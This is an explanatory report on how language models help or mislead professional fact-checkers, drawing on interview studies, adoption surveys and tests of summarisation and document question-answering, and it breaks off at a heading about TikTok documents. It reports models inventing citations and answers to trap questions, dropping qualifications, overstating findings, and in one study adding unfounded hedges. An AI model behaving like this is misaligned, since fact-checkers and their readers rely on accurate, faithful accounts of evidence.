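# How well large language models support human fact-checkers

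## What fact-checkers do and where language models enter the work

Professional fact-checkers test statements against evidence. The work began in newsrooms, and over the past twenty years it has also become a separate profession, with specialised organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States, Full Fact in Britain and Demagog in Poland. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, fact-checkers have had access to large language models, which produce text in reply to written instructions. They use these models to summarise documents, answer questions about them, search for evidence, suggest ratings and draft articles. Whether this helps depends on what each step of the work requires and how easily a person can catch the model's mistakes.

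Some fact-checkers work before publication. A magazine checker, for example, checks each statement in a draft against the writer's sources so that mistakes can be corrected before readers see them. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, call this internal checking and add that it protects the publisher from legal liability. External checkers examine claims already in circulation, such as those in a minister's speech or a widely shared post. They have to choose a claim, find out where it came from without being handed the sources, and publish a judgement on it. Warren and colleagues studied external checkers but expect their findings to apply to internal checkers too, because internal checkers typically do a subset of the same tasks.

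### One claim, from the radio to the published article

Suppose a politician says on morning radio that asylum applications have doubled in a year. Fact-checkers first have to notice the claim. They watch trending posts and live debates, and they take tips from the public, which matter most for private messaging services such as WhatsApp. An editor in Nigeria told Warren and colleagues that his team meets weekly to discuss which claims are trending and which of those it can check. The asylum claim is checkable because applications are counted, but "too many people are coming" is not. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomation, not Automation*, found that none of the five Central European organisations they interviewed had general guidelines for choosing claims. Software already helps find claims by transcribing broadcasts and flagging sentences that look factual. The Nigerian editor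 had worked out for himself that one such tool favoured sentences with figures and superlatives.

Next the checker traces the claim. The politician may have taken it from a headline or from a post that originated abroad, and another organisation may have already checked it. Hrckova and colleagues treat searching for earlier fact-checks and coordinating between teams as a separate stage, which AI researchers had left out of their accounts of fact-checking. One of their interviewees said that false stories often come from Germany, so a team that follows foreign colleagues can predict which stories will reach its own country. A language model can help match versions of a claim across languages.

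The checker then gathers evidence, which Warren and colleagues' interviewees regarded as the core of the job. For the asylum claim, the right source is the migration office's own table rather than a newspaper article about it, because, as a Ukrainian journalist put it, "media will provide interpretation". The checker asks whether the table covers the right period and how the office counted. If the figures are missing or unclear, the checker writes to officials or consults an academic, and waits for a reply. Checkers can use a model at this step for two quite different tasks, answering questions about a file they have already chosen or finding the file in the first place. In mid-2024 the director of a Polish organisation was using customised versions of ChatGPT to extract evidence from long documents, but he was also among six of the ten interviewees who reported bad experiences using chatbots,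 such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, to find evidence.

Suppose the table shows 8,000 applications one year and 16,000 the next but, according to a footnote, the office has included renewals since July, having previously counted them separately. The total doubled, but the number of first-time applicants may not have. A rating is the label a fact-checker gives a claim, such as True, Half True or False, and the claim that applications doubled would probably get one in between. Full Fact and the Italian organisation Pagella Politica publish a verdict of a sentence or more instead of a label. Fact-checkers often decide as a group, and at one Polish organisation the whole team has to agree before an article appears. A model can suggest a rating, though Warren and colleagues' interviewees doubted that any automated system could handle the nuance.

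The article states the claim, the rating and the steps that led to it, with links that let readers repeat the check. At least one editor reviews it. An American journalist recalled redoing the fact-check about seven times as the drafts of a single story changed. Several interviewees whose first language is not English used chatbots to polish their prose or to condense a finished article into bullet points, and a fact-checker in Zimbabwe used ChatGPT to write scripts for video versions.

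### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to estimate which token (a word or fragment of a word) comes next. Given an input, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program selects a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer ends. Developers train the model further so that it follows instructions. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but they still generate the answer one token at a time.

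A language model given the half-finished sentence "Applications rose from 8,000 to" may continue with "16,000" because the migration office's table is in its input. It may also continue with "16,000", or with "12,000", because similar numbers often follow such phrases in its training text. The same computation produces both kinds of continuation, and they read equally well. On its own, a model has no list of the documents from which it learned a given fact, so a reference it produces from memory is also predicted text.

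In retrieval, a program searches a document collection or the web before the model answers, and copies the passages that best match the question into the model's input. This gives the model access to documents that are newer than its training data or were never public, and the answer often includes links the checker can open. Retrieval also adds sources of error. The search may return a news report and miss the official table, or return the table without its footnote. Even with the right passage in its input, the model can make a claim the passage does not support.

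In human writing, fluency and exact detail are weak signs of knowledge, because a page number takes some effort to look up. A language model generates a page number as easily as any other token, so fluency and citations give a checker very little evidence that a paragraph is accurate until someone has opened the citations.

Omission, one of three kinds of error that recur in model output, means leaving out something in the source that a reader needs to understand the claim correctly. For example, a summary that reads "asylum applications doubled, from 8,000 to 16,000" matches the source table but leaves out its footnote about renewals, so the reader draws the wrong conclusion from correct figures.

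Overgeneralisation means stating a conclusion more broadly than the source does. For example, a survey might find that 40% of asylum applicants interviewed in the capital had found work within a year. A model overgeneralises if it summarises this as "40% of asylum seekers find work within a year", because the survey covered only one city.

Hallucination is content that the model's sources do not support, even if it is true. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write investment reports, includes two examples. One report stated that Britain's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited lists the closure on 3 November. Another report gave the value of a company takeover as $35 billion, which other sources confirm, but linked to a page that, according to a web archive, had never existed. A fact-checker has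 to treat the takeover figure as a failure too, because a reader who follows the link finds nothing.

A checker who opens the government page finds the wrong date in a minute. The omitted footnote is harder to catch because nothing in the summary points to it. To find it, the checker has to read the table and its notes, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

### What fact-checkers ask of software

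The study by Hrckova and colleagues is useful because it records what fact-checkers wanted before ChatGPT was released. The researchers interviewed nine fact-checkers in Slovakia, Czechia and Poland between December 2021 and February 2022. They then surveyed 24 people from 20 European countries, who represented about 62% of the active European members of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the body that sets standards for fact-checking. Respondents rated 13 problems by how often they met them, from 1 to 6, and how hard they found them, from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the two medians for each problem to get an urgency score out of 30.

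Fact-checkers most urgently needed help monitoring the large volume of possible claims and finding evidence, especially in official documents, videos and statistics that are hard to locate. They also wanted help finding other versions of false claims they had already dealt with. They enjoyed judging whether a claim was true and did not see it as a problem, and the researchers saw no urgent need to build tools for it.

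Much of the computer science research on automating fact-checking had focused on the part of the work that fact-checkers liked doing themselves. Warren and colleagues cite a content analysis in which only 31% of papers aiming to automate fact-checking included a method for retrieving evidence. The systems that did retrieve evidence tended to use Wikipedia and news articles, but Hrckova and colleagues' interviewees never used Wikipedia to verify a claim.

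*The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024) is based on interviews with 38 people at 29 organisations on six continents. The uses they had in mind for generative AI depended on the kind of organisation and included quality control in editing, analysing trends in investigations, and teaching the public to judge information.

In June and July 2024, Warren and colleagues asked ten interviewees what a tool would have to show fact-checkers before they could rely on it. The answers varied with the stakes. Few interviewees cared how the software spotted claims, since a bad suggestion does little harm. When it gathered evidence, they wanted to see which sources it had searched, with what terms, and why it had rated a passage as relevant. An American journalist said she would still click through to every source to check that the tool had reported it accurately.

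Interviewees wanted ratings to come with the reasoning and the reasons for doubt. Many detection tools return a percentage, which several interviewees could not use. The Polish director asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" A colleague in Poland said that a bare score would make him more sceptical, but that a warning that a key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers would be very useful. Most interviewees also wanted to be able to replicate the tool's work, because their readers expect to replicate the fact-check. Some avoided paid software because readers without a subscription could not repeat the step.

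Ten interviews, all in English, are a small sample, though no new themes emerged in the last two. The German and Ukrainian teams interviewed in *From Trust to Truth* (Solopova, 2025) gave similar but blunter accounts. Most had looked into using ChatGPT to summarise long reports or find passages in them. The research service of the broadcaster Rundfunk Berlin-Brandenburg found that GPT-based tools were sometimes helpful but frequently invented source details such as page numbers. VoxUkraine's fact-checking team tried several times to define a task for software around its database of propaganda fact-checks, but could not identify one that it would hand to an AI agent.

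Solopova's account suggests why. The software did well on easy cases, which take a person little time, and failed on the difficult ones, where the team could have used the help. VoxUkraine also found that the tools missed falsehoods more often than they raised false alarms, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use them as a filter. This is weak evidence about what a current model could do, because it comes from one team and one database, with tools from 2025 or earlier.

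More recent interviews show wider use and much the same complaints. For *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations operating in 41 countries. Some only typed questions into a chatbot, while others had developed in-house systems or chatbots for the public. They gave the models an assisting role under human direction, and reported hallucinations, difficulty tracing an answer's source, and uneven quality across languages. A companion article on the same interviews, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), lists uses including transcription, summarising, evidence gathering and searching for earlier fact-checks, and names fabricated citations among the problems. The journal received that article in January 2026, so these interviews too predate the newest models.

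Better models may well invent fewer page numbers and handle Ukrainian or Nigerian English better. Fact-checkers will probably still need steps that others can retrace, because they cannot publish even a correct answer without visible evidence.

### Adoption and workload

The best current figures on fact-checkers' use of AI come from the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). The network surveyed its members in February 2026, and 141 organisations in 71 countries, 77.5% of the membership, responded. Of these, 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work and another 27.7% had tested them without adopting them. The share using no AI was 5.1%, down from 20% a year earlier.

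| Use of AI tools | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Research or information gathering | 77.4% |
| Translation | 55.5% |
| Producing images, video or audio | 37.2% |
| Writing or editing | 30.7% |

"AI tools" can include image search and speech transcription as well as language models, so the share that relies on language models may well be lower. The answers also describe organisations, so one user on a staff of eight may be enough for an organisation to answer yes. Gathering information is by far the most common use. It is also the step where fact-checkers in 2022 most wanted help and where chatbots had most disappointed those in 2024. When asked about the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role and 5.8% expected it to lead, down from 12.9%.

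Fact-checkers are under pressure to use these tools partly because their resources are shrinking. In 2025, 38.3% of the organisations cut full-time staff, while 23.4% added some, and 45.3% lost revenue. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) of fact-checking projects worldwide recorded continuing losses, although most projects survived. At GlobalFact, the trade's annual conference, the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, said that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

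AI also gives fact-checkers more to check. Nearly half of the surveyed organisations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), false content generated with AI now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

Most of the tools in routine use help at the start of the process. Full Fact sells one that transcribes speech and picks out claims. In Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking*, eight organisations said they could extract claims in under an hour with it, and five had made it their main monitoring tool. These are users' estimates published on the maker's own website, and they cover speed but not how many claims the tool misses.

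In west Africa, DUBAWA has built a similar tool for radio, which transcribes programmes and extracts claims for journalists to verify. Radio is a sensible target because claims made live on air often go undocumented, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The tool would give a checker the asylum claim as one line in a list, and the checker would still have to do all the verification.

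DUBAWA's chatbot, available on its website and on WhatsApp, covers far more of the fact-checking process. Qazini's *Building AI That Knows Africa* describes how the chatbot retrieves current information from the web and gives members of the public a verdict within seconds when they type in a claim. If it omits a footnote, no fact-checker can catch the omission before the verdict reaches the reader.

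## How summaries drop qualifications and overstate findings

A summary can mislead a fact-checker even if it contains no false sentences. The asylum figures, for example, would mislead without their footnote. Two measures distinguish this problem from inaccuracy. Support is the share of a summary's statements that the source backs, and coverage is the share of the source's important points that the summary includes.

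- support = supported statements ÷ all statements in the summary
- coverage = key points kept ÷ key points in the source

Suppose a minister says that a new scheme gets refugees into work, and a fact-checker asks a model to summarise the ministry's evaluation. The evaluation has ten key points, three of which are qualifications. The summary has six statements, each matching one key point.

| Key point in the evaluation | In the summary? |
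|---|---|
| The scheme began in January 2024 | Yes |
| It combines language lessons with a work placement | Yes |
| 400 refugees took part | Yes |
| A year later, 52% of them had a job | Yes |
| Among refugees outside the scheme, 38% had a job | Yes |
| The scheme costs €3,000 per person | Yes |
| Most placements were in hotels and care homes | No |
| Qualification: staff admitted the applicants who spoke the language best | No |
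| Qualification: the scheme ran only in the capital | No |
| Qualification: one hour of paid work a week counts as a job | No |

The evaluation backs all six statements, so support is 6 ÷ 6, or 100%. Coverage is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, and coverage of the qualifications is 0 ÷ 3, or 0%. A checker who compares every sentence of the summary with the evaluation will find nothing to correct. The checker might well rate the minister's claim True because the gap between 52% and 38% looks like good evidence for it, even though the people whom staff admitted may have been the most likely to find work anyway, and some of their "jobs" may be only an hour a week.

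The checker would have had little warning from the overall coverage score either, because a summary with all three qualifications and three of the other points would also score 60%.

Coverage also depends on who lists the key points. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two models grade how much various details of medical consultations mattered. The grades agreed barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is complete agreement. Kappa rose to 0.66 with a written rubric, although the researchers had also changed the pair of models and the set of details. A fact-checker already has something close to a rubric, because a point is key if it could change the claim's rating. A model given only the document and the word "summarise" can't apply that test, because it hasn't been given the claim.

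### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The largest study of overgeneralisation is *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025). They compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2 in January 2024, and added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek in March 2025. Developers have since replaced all ten. The models produced 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals, and 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles.

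Two researchers coded each text for three ways of making a result sound broader than it was. The first was turning a finding about particular people into a statement about a whole category, which linguists call a generic. For example, a trial had found that two stated weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the comparison and the time limit. The second was changing the past tense to the present, as when a finding that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became a claim that it "does not significantly increase" them. The third was turning a description into advice, for example that doctors should consider a particular diet.

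A text counted as generalised if its results contained at least one of these forms. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them and agreed closely with the others (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). The coding is therefore reliable, but it treats the coffee sentence and the dulaglutide sentence alike. A fact-checker would care far more about the second drug claim's missing conditions than about a verb tense. The coding also uses the original text as the standard, whether or not the evidence justified a broader conclusion.

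Twenty of the 100 original medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. The table gives the number of summaries, out of 100, in which Peters and Chin-Yee found one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
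| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Across all the abstracts, summaries from six of the ten models differed significantly from the originals. Those from GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not, but this is weak reassurance because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was twice that of the abstracts. Models had less room to introduce generalisations when summarising the general science abstracts, since 88 of those 100 already contained a generalised conclusion.

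For the full articles, the researchers compared the models' output with *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts write short summaries of clinical studies for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek generalised much more often than the experts' did (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

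### Reading the odds ratio

The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it does not. Among the medical abstracts the odds of a generalised conclusion were 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Among ChatGPT-4o's summaries they were 65 ÷ 35, or about 1.86. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of about 7.4, although the share of texts with a generalised conclusion rose only 3.25 times, from 20% to 65%. (Peters and Chin-Yee's own figure for ChatGPT-4o is 9, from a statistical model that covers all their abstract summaries and adjusts for the prompt and other settings.)

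Odds ratios and ratios of shares differ more as an event becomes more common. For LLaMA 3.3, the study reports an odds ratio of 39, but a share that starts at 20% can grow at most fivefold, to 100%.

The figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio, so it does not mean that models overgeneralised in five times as many summaries as the experts, even though the study's abstract describes it as "nearly five times more likely". If experts had generalised in 20% of their summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 55%. If the experts' share had been 50%, the models' would be 83%. The confidence interval is wide, but all of it lies well above 1, the value at which the two groups would have equal odds. The ratio does not measure how serious each overgeneralisation was, and it applies to three models, one type of article and one unusually careful group of human writers.

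### Accuracy prompts, temperature and newer models

When the prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). The share of DeepSeek's summaries with such conclusions rose from 46% to 87%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the overall increase to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they did not test that explanation. The prompt also didn't mention samples, dates or conditions, and one that did might have worked better. Telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step had no significant effect overall.

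Temperature is the setting that controls how often the program selects a less likely token. At 0, where the program almost always selects the most likely token, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, based on 400 summaries. This result is of limited use to fact-checkers working in an ordinary chat window, which usually has no temperature control.

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. The number of generalised summaries rose from 51 to 89 between versions of LLaMA and from 19 to 40 between versions of Claude, though ChatGPT-4.5 improved on ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect this is because developers train models on the preferences of human raters, who favour confident, widely applicable answers over precise, hedged ones. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

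Nobody appears to have repeated the study on the models of late 2026, so the evidence about them comes from related tests. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate one-sentence research findings. ChatGPT-5 rated generic statements about one point more credible than laypeople did on a five-point scale. The people and models also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result. Among the people, 6% chose the bare form, "XYZ is an effective treatment", and 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare form 52% of the time, while DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's. This questionnaire tested preferences rather than summarising, but the results make it less likely that the problem had disappeared by GPT-5.

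Invented content has become rarer in at least some document tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports no hallucinations or distortions by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75 answers about cancer research papers. Both left out content that experts had included, and in general the larger models omitted more than the smaller ones. Most of these omissions reflected differences in emphasis or detail and did not show that a model had misunderstood the paper, but a fact-checker may still need the missing detail.

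A similar pattern appears when AI systems write whole papers. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people audited five finished papers and found that the numbers were almost always right. The remaining errors, one or two per paper, were sentences that claimed a result for a wider class of methods or settings than the study had tested. Fact-checkers often check the figures first, and that check would not catch these errors.

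### Council meetings and press summaries

Political fact-checkers read more transcripts than clinical trials. *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) reports a test on local government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, led the test of ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Her team gave each tool three prompts for a short summary of about 200 words and three for a long one of about 500, and ran every prompt five times.

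The short summaries from every tool except Gemini 2.5 Pro were better than those written by people, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The simplest prompt, "Give me a short summary of this document", produced the most accurate results, ahead of one that asked for key details and one that listed six questions, such as who spoke and which items the council approved.

The tools' long summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions and had more hallucinations than their short ones. ChatGPT-4o, the best tool overall, got facts wrong or invented them less than 1% of the time, but it left out many of the facts in the human versions. Each long summary took a person three to four hours and a tool about a minute.

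Some of the missing half may be a matter of taste. Two people who each condense a three-hour meeting into 500 words will choose different facts, and Schellmann does not report how far two human summaries would have overlapped. She also does not separate lost qualifications from other lost facts, so a checker cannot tell from this test how often a summary would shorten "voted for the budget, subject to the audit" to "voted for the budget".

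The press team of the journal *Science* ran a longer test of ChatGPT Plus, using 2024 models. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, said in Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that the team had covered about 64 papers with three largely unchanged prompts. Staff who had already written about a paper rated the model's summary of it, and the scores averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. The raters knew which summaries came from the model, and it might have replaced their own work, so the scores are less useful than the examples.

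ChatGPT wrote the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds" for a study that had found a correlation between childhood body mass index and schizophrenia. Eisenstadt said in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* that she would have had to read the entire study, including its methods, to catch the error. The same is true of a summary that leaves out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. ChatGPT did better on review articles, whose authors had already put the research in context.

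### Prompts and checks that look for missing caveats

If a general request for accuracy can backfire, a fact-checker might try explicit rules against overstatement. In a preliminary test for *Paper Pilot* (2026), two models, one of them GPT-4o mini, revised carefully hedged paragraphs to make them more polished and compelling for a top journal. All 45 revisions overstated the findings. Rules against overclaiming cut the rate to between 60% and 63% and stopped the models from adding superlatives, but the models still deleted some hedges. The paragraphs were synthetic and the prompt encouraged exaggeration, so a plain request for a summary that keeps the qualifications might do better.

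Current models can also err towards caution. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra added qualifications with no basis in the original paragraph. In passages analysing results, its rewrites contained 1.30 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals and 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's rewrites. When the prompt asked for scientific accuracy and did not mention reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as under the peer-review prompt. It added fewer when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, and almost none when asked only to polish the text.

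Two doctoral students then checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers. The authors' claims that the model had retracted were mostly too strong, but most of the qualifications it had added were redundant.

Asking for accuracy thus had the opposite effect on these models from its effect on most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested. However, the tasks differ, and a summary with a cautious tone can still omit the source's own caveats. A summary of the refugee scheme could include a warning that other factors may have played a part, but leave out that staff had chosen the best speakers. The vague warning would make the summary look more careful without giving the checker anything to investigate.

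Using a second model to check a summary works badly for detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues took complete notes of medical consultations and made altered copies, removing a fact in 293 and adding or changing one in 202. They then tried eight designs for a checking model that read the transcript and the note. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinguishing flawed notes from complete ones and 0.5 means chance, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Rewording the instructions or taking votes among several answers did not produce a usable detector.

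The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. It missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions, even though the complete transcript was available. A fact-checker can use the same method by asking for a list of the source's population, period, definitions and exclusions, with the page for each, before asking for a summary. If the check finds no omissions, that is only weak evidence that the summary is complete.

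Researchers are also working on detectors that developers can build into software. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source, for instance "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should fall noticeably only if the summary contains the fact. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries and four small open models, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.64 for the best rival method. After the researchers corrected for harmless rewording, the scores fell to around 0.6. Someone must also choose which fact to test, which is the hard part for a checker who has not read the source.

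Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, address that difficulty for hospital records. Their detector learns which sentences tend to matter from clinicians' past summaries, and it checks a new summary in under 20 seconds for at most 13 cents. A similar detector could in principle learn from a fact-checking organisation's archive, though a political claim may depend on a sentence that no previous fact-check needed.

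### Human summaries overstate too

Some overstatement is already in the source. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than the discussion sections of the same papers. A model that sees only the abstract can therefore produce a summary that is fully supported by the abstract but still overstates the finding. Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% in machine-learning abstracts after ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with authors using language models but does not prove that they did.

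Conclusions of clinical trials sometimes omit the main result or emphasise a subgroup that did better, a practice known as spin. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* describes a way to detect spin that relies on its tendency to mislead models. The researchers asked models whether cancer trials had succeeded, giving them either the title and abstract or only the conclusions. If a model classed a trial as negative from the abstract but positive from the conclusions, the conclusions probably contained spin. The method raises false alarms, but a fact-checker can use it to decide which papers to read in full.

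Summaries written by people also leave things out. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes in two public collections of medical consultations and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. In the larger collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports a hallucination rate of 40.6% for plain-language summaries by human experts and 9.6% for scientific summaries by models. The summaries came from different datasets, and the experts had probably added background to help lay readers, so the comparison doesn't reliably show which writer a checker should trust.

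Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers also have reasons to make research sound important, but their comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch* does not cover press releases. A model summary may be no worse than a university press release, if that is the fact-checker's alternative. But the *Journal Watch* result shows that people can write short summaries without broadening the findings, and fact-checkers are closer to the experts who write those summaries than to press officers.

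Even a faithful sentence can mislead a reader outside the field. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, laypeople took generic findings to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. A fact-checker without training in medicine may therefore read "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" more broadly than the doctor who wrote it would.

### Deciding what to read

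Omissions do least harm when a summary only helps someone choose which documents to open. CJR describes Civic Sunlight, a service that turns hours of council meetings into newsletters for about twenty towns, mostly in Maine, with links to the relevant moment in the video. The Beacon, a nonprofit newsroom in Kansas City, has tested using models to find story ideas in transcripts of public meetings, according to Newspack's *What The Beacon learned after a year of testing AI*. A reporter who watches the clip can still hear a condition that the newsletter missed, but has no reason to watch if the newsletter leaves out the item altogether.

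Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, define the value of a summary as V = R × U ÷ C, where R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, U is whether the reader can act on the text, and C is the effort of reading it. Shortening a summary lowers C and at first raises its value. Below some length, the summary loses the conditions that make a finding valid, and both U and V fall sharply. The formula is an illustration, and Spitale and Germani have not measured its terms. It is useful because it lets the critical length depend on the reader's question. A checker deciding whether the refugee evaluation is worth opening needs to know that it compares employment rates, while one rating the minister's claim needs to know how staff chose the participants.

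One objection is that critics compare machine summaries with an expert's, when the alternative is often to read nothing. This is a reasonable objection when a fact-checker has a hundred committee transcripts and one afternoon. It no longer applies once the checker has found the right transcript, because they can then read the relevant pages.

Spitale and Germani worry most about reuse. A summary made for sorting documents may end up in a shared folder, where a colleague later takes it as an account of the evidence. They present this as a prediction, since nobody has tracked a machine summary as it is reused this way, but they point to a precedent from before language models. In a network of scientific papers about one claim, authors repeated findings without their conditions until hypotheses were treated as facts, and the distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications.

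Links back to the source reduce the risk if they lead to the passage that contains the qualification. In the refugee example, a link from the 52% figure to the employment table would let the colleague confirm the figure, but they would still have to find the page on admissions to learn whom staff had let into the scheme.

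## Unsupported statements and lost attribution when models answer from documents

Fact-checkers often want to ask a question about a set of documents rather than get a summary. A checker with ten transcripts of parliamentary hearings on asylum may want to know what officials said about renewals, or who first gave a particular figure. Several products now let users upload such files and ask a model questions about them.

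Some of these products copy every document into the model's input before the question. Others use retrieval to give the model only the passages that best match the question. These retrieval products often add citations that let the checker open the passage cited for each statement.

Retrieval can miss relevant passages. A search for "renewals" may not find a statement by an official who called them "extensions." It may also return a passage without its context, such as a speaker's name that appears only at the top of the previous page. Questions about the whole collection, such as how many witnesses opposed the policy, are harder still because the answer depends on passages scattered across every file. Citations show the checker only the passages the model received, not those the search missed.

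Copying everything into the prompt avoids these gaps if the documents fit. The model then has to pick out a few relevant lines from what may be hundreds of thousands of words, and it can mix up two witnesses or invent a plausible detail where the documents give none.

### What happens as the input grows

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured the effect of length on 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A program generated the documents from a database of known facts, so it could score every answer without a human or another model as judge. Some questions were traps about things that appeared nowhere in the documents or details that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions for which a model made up an answer.

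The table gives this rate for five of the models, each at its most favourable temperature. An input of 32,000 tokens is roughly 24,000 English words.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

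At the shortest length, GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers of all 35 models, and the median was about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested had rates of at least 10%. GLM 4.6 looked dependable at 32,000 tokens but invented answers to most of the trap questions at 200,000, a length its developers say it can handle.

A model that is good at finding facts in documents may still make up answers when the documents don't contain them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about single documents but made up answers to about half of the questions about things that weren't there. A checker who tries out a tool by asking questions with known answers will therefore learn little about what it does when the files don't contain the answer. Adding a few questions about things that are definitely not in the files would help test this.

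Setting the temperature to 0 made overgeneralisation less common in Peters and Chin-Yee's summaries, but it did not consistently reduce fabrications here. A higher temperature produced fewer fabrications in slightly more than half of the combinations of model, length and hardware.

These rates are a poor guide to the paid products that many fact-checkers use, because Roig tested no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Documents generated from templates are also much tidier than a hearing transcript. The effect of length is more likely than the exact percentages to hold in fact-checkers' work.

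### Three hundred documents about TikTok

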